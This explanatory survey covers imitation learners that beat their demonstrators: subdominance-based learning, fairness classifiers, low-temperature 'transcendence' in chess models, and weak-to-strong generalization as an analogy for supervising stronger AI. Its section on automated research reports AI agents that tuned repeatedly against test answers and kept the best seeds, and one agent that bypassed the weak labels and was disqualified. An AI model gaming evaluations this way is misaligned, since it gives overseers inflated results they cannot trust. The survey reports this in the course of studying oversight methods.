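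### Demonstrators who settle for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people facing hard decisions often satisfice, meaning they take the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos et al., 2025) applies this idea to demonstrations. For example, a beginner landing a simulated spacecraft may accept a slow, jerky descent as long as the spacecraft does not crash.

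They define an aspiration as a set of cost weights, a stretch of the trajectory and a threshold that the cost of that stretch must stay below. A trajectory is acceptable if it meets all the demonstrator's aspirations. The learner never finds out what the aspirations are, and they may change as the demonstrator gains skill or gets tired.

For aspirations about whole trajectories, their theorem states that a trajectory with zero subdominance against a demonstration is acceptable to the person who gave it. Zero subdominance means that the learner's trajectory has no higher cost than the demonstration on any feature, so its total cost is no higher under any non-negative weights. Since the demonstration was below the person's thresholds, the learner's trajectory is too.

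That last step assumes that people find their own demonstrations acceptable. The coffee user may not, because they spill coffee only for lack of a better option. They might still reject a robot that spills slightly less.

Shah and colleagues drop the search for cost weights and train the policy directly:

1. Run the current policy and add up each cost feature.
2. Compare the totals with the demonstrations and compute the subdominance.
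3. Use the negative of the subdominance as the reward, and adjust the policy by reinforcement learning so that actions from runs with low subdominance become more likely.
4. Repeat.

Another version compares short stretches, so that the learner can use a good landing at the end of a poor flight.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each from a suboptimal policy, and on spacecraft landings by non-expert people with a game controller. These are average true returns for the version that compares whole trajectories. T-REX, which learns a reward from rankings, used the same cost features:

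| Task | Held-out demonstrations | GAIL | T-REX | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 200 | 199 | 198 |
| Landing | 113 | 256 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 601 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| Two-legged runner | 686 | 1,595 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Two-legged walker | 891 | 489 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Landing, human demonstrators | 173 | −254 | −310 | 193 |

It was the only one of these methods to beat the average demonstration on every task. With human demonstrators, though, its lead was small. The best person scored 303, and the other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6.

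Shah and colleagues also compared how often each learner's runs dominated held-out demonstrations with how often one random demonstration dominated another. For the version in the table, the ratio of these two rates ranged from 1.03 in the landing task to 2.64 in the pole task. On the hopper, GAIL had a ratio of 6.40 but a lower return than the demonstrators, while T-REX had a ratio of 0 and the highest return. A learner can therefore dominate demonstrations on the listed features without earning a high true return, or earn a high return without dominating them, even when a designer chose the features for the task.

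The researchers chose features that lead to success when an agent minimises them, such as the squared angle of the pole. They did not compare their method with a policy trained without demonstrations to minimise an equal mix of those features. As with the bad driver, some of the improvement may have come from the features alone.

### Decisions that are fairer than the examples

The same method can apply to decisions about people. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) trained a classifier to beat reference decisions on prediction error and three measures of unequal treatment between groups. Lower is better for all four, but the three fairness measures conflict, and people disagree about how to weigh them. The two tasks were predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year and predicting whether someone would reoffend.

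The classifier beat between 96% and 100% of the reference decisions on all four measures at once, depending on the dataset and the amount of noise. On the income data without added noise, the best existing method beat 42%. On the reoffending data without added noise, two existing methods also reached 100%. Other algorithms produced the reference decisions, so the study does not show that the classifier outperforms human judges. Memarrast and colleagues also warn that the method does not account for any kind of fairness outside the list, and that a classifier that beats very unfair decisions may still be unfair.

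### Where the guarantee fails

A missing feature can turn an apparent improvement into a loss. Suppose both coffee demonstrations went around an open laptop, while the robot achieves (5, 3) by carrying the cup over it. If the user assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute and each spill and 10 to a pass over the laptop, both demonstrations have a total penalty of 14 and the robot's run has 18. The robot still has zero subdominance, because passing over the laptop is not a listed feature. In Syed and Schapire's bound, a missing feature appears as an approximation error that grows with the planning horizon. If the listed features misstate the true reward by up to 0.05 per state and γ = 0.9, this error alone lowers the guaranteed return by 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1 unit.

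Shah and colleagues describe a case in which no feature represents failure. Every state has a cost of 10 except the goal, which has a cost of 0. A demonstration that passes through four states before the goal has a total cost of 40, and a slower success that passes through six has a total of 60. A run that crashes in its third state has a total of only 30, so it dominates the demonstration. They fix this by adding a cost to runs that end early, but the designer has to notice the problem first.

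A feature with an ideal middle value has no single good direction. Suppose the user wants the robot to hand over the cup at 20 centimetres per second, and the demonstrators managed 30 and 25. Both were too fast, so a designer might specify that lower speed is always better. A robot that hands over the cup at 2 centimetres per second would then count as better than both demonstrators on this feature, although its speed is 18 away from the ideal and theirs were only 10 and 5 away. The designer can fix this by replacing speed with its distance from 20, but only if they already know the ideal speed.

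Even when the feature list is complete and the directions are correct, the learner may have no room to improve on the demonstrations. Suppose minutes and spills physically cannot add up to less than 14. The demonstrations at (10, 4) and (6, 8) are then both on the frontier, where a gain on one feature requires a loss on the other. Dominating both would require at most 6 minutes and at most 4 spills, which is impossible. The lowest total subdominance is now 6, and (8, 6) achieves it, so the learner may end up with the same result as feature matching. If the first demonstrator chose (10, 4) because they hate spills, this result gives them two more spills than they demonstrated.

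Constrained demonstrators are more promising, because a robot with extra actions may be able to improve on every feature at once. But the robot must not do worse on any feature, so each one that a designer adds to guard against omissions makes a dominating policy harder to find. A shorter list makes the search easier, but the resulting policy may do badly on a feature the list omits, for example by carrying coffee over a laptop.

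## When a trained model outperforms those it imitates

A learner can sometimes outperform its demonstrators without being given a reward, ranking or list of features, by imitating many people and then ignoring their rarer choices. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to describe a model that earns a higher average reward than the best demonstrator in its training data.

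### Sampling and voting

In their theory, k demonstrators face the same situations, and a randomly chosen one supplies each recorded choice. With unlimited data, the model that best predicts the recordings reproduces the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i chooses y in situation x. Sampling from f̄ amounts to picking a demonstrator at random for every choice. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model finds it 60% of the time.

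But the model can change the original probabilities before sampling, usually by raising each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature, and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose 70% of the recorded choices in some state are right and the other 30% all make the same error. The model is then right 70% of the time at τ = 1, 84% at τ = 0.5 and 99.98% at τ = 0.1. In the limit as τ approaches zero, it always makes the most common choice, the one that would win a vote among the demonstrators.

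Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best demonstrator at all sufficiently low sampling temperatures if, and only if, a model that always makes the most common choice does. The comparison uses performance averaged over all test situations, so the most common choice may still be wrong in some of them.

The condition holds for a single demonstrator who usually chooses correctly but sometimes picks at random. It also holds for specialists who are each perfect in their own area and choose at random elsewhere. With five specialists and ten options, the right option gets 28% of the recorded choices and each wrong one gets 8%, so the vote is always right. If the questions divide evenly between the five areas, each specialist alone is right 28% of the time.

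### When most demonstrators share an error

Suppose 60% of the recorded choices in a state share one error and the other 40% are right. A model that samples from these choices is right 40% of the time in that state, but a model that picks the most common choice is always wrong. If the 60% were instead spread evenly over six different errors, the most common choice would be right.

If 70% of the demonstrated choices are right in half of a task's states and the other half have this shared error, sampling is right 55% of the time and the vote is right 50% of the time. The vote does better than sampling when the first kind of state makes up more than four-sevenths of the total.

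A vote therefore removes errors that differ between demonstrators and reinforces the ones they share. In the portal experiment, a learner that made the most common choice would never use a portal, because almost every demonstrator walked past each one. Lowering the temperature would not level the coffee user's cup, because the cup is tilted in every recording. If a joystick never allows a diagonal step, that step has a recorded probability of zero, which stays zero at every temperature.

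### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained three models only on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to a board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

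At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

In 100 games played by the first model, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This unevenness is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they blunder, and different players blundering in different ways.

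To explain the third model's failure, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found that the variation fell as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who makes random errors. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most middle-game positions. Most positions after about move 15 occur only once, so the model cannot learn which move most players choose in them and has to generalise from similar positions.

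Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Three ways to exceed the sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the vote "skill denoising" in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and add two other mechanisms, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They tested all three on text by simulated writers about a fictional world, whose facts the models could not already know. When each writer knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on text from 100 writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

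Skill selection works when people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer has the opposite record. On an even mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that samples from the mixture is right 78% of the time. The model doesn't need a low sampling temperature to outperform them, because the expert on a topic is more likely to answer questions about it. For their impossibility result, Zhang and colleagues assumed that all demonstrators were equally likely to answer every question.

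For sampling to beat both of two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

must hold. Here rₐ(x) is a's expected reward in situation x, and g(a | x) is the share of the recordings of x that come from a. In words, whoever is better at something must tend to supply more of the data about it. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each writer knew only 1% of the facts, given enough writers who mostly kept to their own subjects.

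Selection can therefore overcome a common misconception if the people who hold it say little about the subject. Robot demonstrations rarely benefit from such selection, because an operator who has to carry a cup across a table records the part they do badly along with the rest.

In skill generalization, a model combines facts that no single writer knew together. For example, one writer might know which country someone was born in, and another might know that country's capital. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that one writer could answer alone. On questions that needed two writers' knowledge, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

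Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised accuracy above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because some writer knew the answer to each step. They also say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A learner may also know things that its demonstrators do not. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. Their procedure has three steps:

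1. Train a small pretrained model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples.
2. Train a large pretrained model on these weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to show what it can achieve.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model is 60% accurate, and a strong model is 70% accurate when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same procedure and measure.

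Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The strong models almost always beat the weak ones, but the amount recovered varied greatly:

| Task | PGR from simply training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest strong models | A loss that rewards confidence, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
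| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more for small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the strong model on the text of the answers, which added about 10 to 20 points |

The last task is the closest to inferring what people want, and it had the worst results. A positive PGR also does not show that the strong model learned anything from the weak labels. In chess, some strong models trained on labels from much weaker ones did worse than the same models did without any training on puzzles.

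The auxiliary confidence loss lets the strong model overrule the weak labels:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far a prediction is from its target. f(x) is the strong model's prediction, f̂(x) is that prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and f_w(x) is the weak label. The weight α rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest models. If the weak model gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the strong model gives it 80%, ordinary training pulls the strong model towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825.

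This helps if the strong model is usually right when the two disagree, but it also reinforces the strong model's own confident errors. With smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Setting the rounding threshold also required knowing that half of the examples in each dataset were positive.

### Which errors the strong model copies

With unlimited data, a strong model trained to match the weak labels should reproduce them perfectly, which would make the PGR zero. Training on limited data ends before this happens. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy on the chatbot task often rose and then fell before the strong model had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

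Larger models copied fewer of the weak model's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues therefore varied how easy the errors were to predict. When the wrong labels were random, the strong model became far more accurate than its labels. It improved very little when the weak model used a subset of the strong model's features, so that the strong model could reproduce every error.

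In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence stating the weak label. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. As with robots, it matters whether errors are random or systematic, but here a systematic error does harm only if the learner can easily predict it.

### Why the strong model can correct its labels

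*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers one explanation of how a model can correct errors in the labels it learns from. It assumes that examples with a wrong label, or none, are similar to many correctly labelled examples. If a weak model mislabels one film review but gets most similar reviews right, a model that learns from those labels and treats similar reviews alike will correct the error. The assumption fails if the weak model mislabels every sarcastic review, because the similar reviews are then mislabelled too.

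*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) instead relates the improvement to the strong model's inability to fit the weak labels. For predictions of a number, scored by squared error, it proves that

error(strong model) ≤ error(weak model) − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If the weak model's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.09, the strong model's error is at most 0.16.

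The proof can be understood geometrically. The functions the strong model can learn form a region, and the weak model is a point outside it. Training selects the point in the region nearest the weak model. If the region is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, this nearest point is closer than the weak model to everything in the region, including the true function if it lies there. The theorem adds error terms to account for limited data and for a true function slightly outside the region.

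The result is attractive because measuring the misfit doesn't require correct labels. But if the truth lies far outside the region, a large misfit may only reflect the strong model's own errors. If the strong model can reproduce the weak labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The set of functions a neural network can learn is convex if training adjusts only a final linear layer, but usually not if it adjusts the whole network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. They also drop the convexity assumption by averaging k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

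Another explanation is that the two models have different knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a strong model with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after learning from a weak model with 70%. If both models answer the same 45 of 100 questions correctly, at least one of them is right on 85, which leaves room to reach 75. If the strong model's 60 correct answers were all among the weak model's 70, combining their knowledge could not raise accuracy above 70%.

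### Automated research on the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes using AI agents to search for better methods. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, both from the open Qwen family. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. This is far below Burns and colleagues' best results on language tasks. However, the models and data were different, and Burns and colleagues also did poorly on chat preferences, so the result is not a failed replication.

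Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, then reached a PGR of 0.97 after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines this with the strong model's initial opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, while the weak model, which is right 60% of the time on such questions, picks B. The probability of A is then

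0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%

The method trains the strong model on these revised probabilities, uses the improved model to estimate the labels' reliability again, and repeats.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had used to develop it. The second-best method reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much weaker on code.

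Wen and colleagues also tried the reliability method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It was the only idea they tested at that scale, and it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They say that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them might work.

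The figure of 0.97 also calls for some caution, because the agents could score their predictions against the correct answers as often as they liked, and some repeatedly tried random seeds and kept the best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into tuning data. The results on mathematics and coding are therefore better evidence, although the researchers retuned the methods' settings for those tasks.

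One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and used that answer instead of the weak labels. The researchers disqualified it for bypassing the weak model. Its method was in effect voting, which works on those problems as long as wrong answers differ from one another.

### How closely this resembles human supervision

Burns and colleagues describe two main ways in which their results may be too optimistic. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human text, whereas the strong models in the experiments had not been trained to imitate weaker models. A model supervised by people could therefore copy their errors much more easily than the strong models copied those of their weak supervisors. The test with the weak label in the prompt suggests how damaging that could be.

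During pretraining, the strong models had probably also seen text by people who could answer questions like those in the tests, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that the text had stated explicitly. But nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human ability.

An experiment with images partly addresses this second concern. An old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy labelled pictures for a newer model that had been pretrained on images without labels. The newer model reached 64.2% when trained on these labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. A model can therefore exceed its supervisor at a task even if its pretraining included no answers to that task, at least when the pretraining taught it useful features.

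Burns and colleagues also measured only how accurately their reward models predicted preferences. They did not use those models to train another model, the step at which Tien and colleagues' accurate reward networks failed.

The experiments also use correct answers that don't come from the supervisor. On the chatbot task, human preferences are the correct answers and the small model that supervises makes the errors. When people supervise a more capable system directly, their judgements contain the errors and are also the main evidence of what they want. If an operator steers around a laptop and a strong model confidently prefers the straight path, the confidence loss reinforces the model's preference as if the detour were a mistake, whether or not the operator meant to take it.
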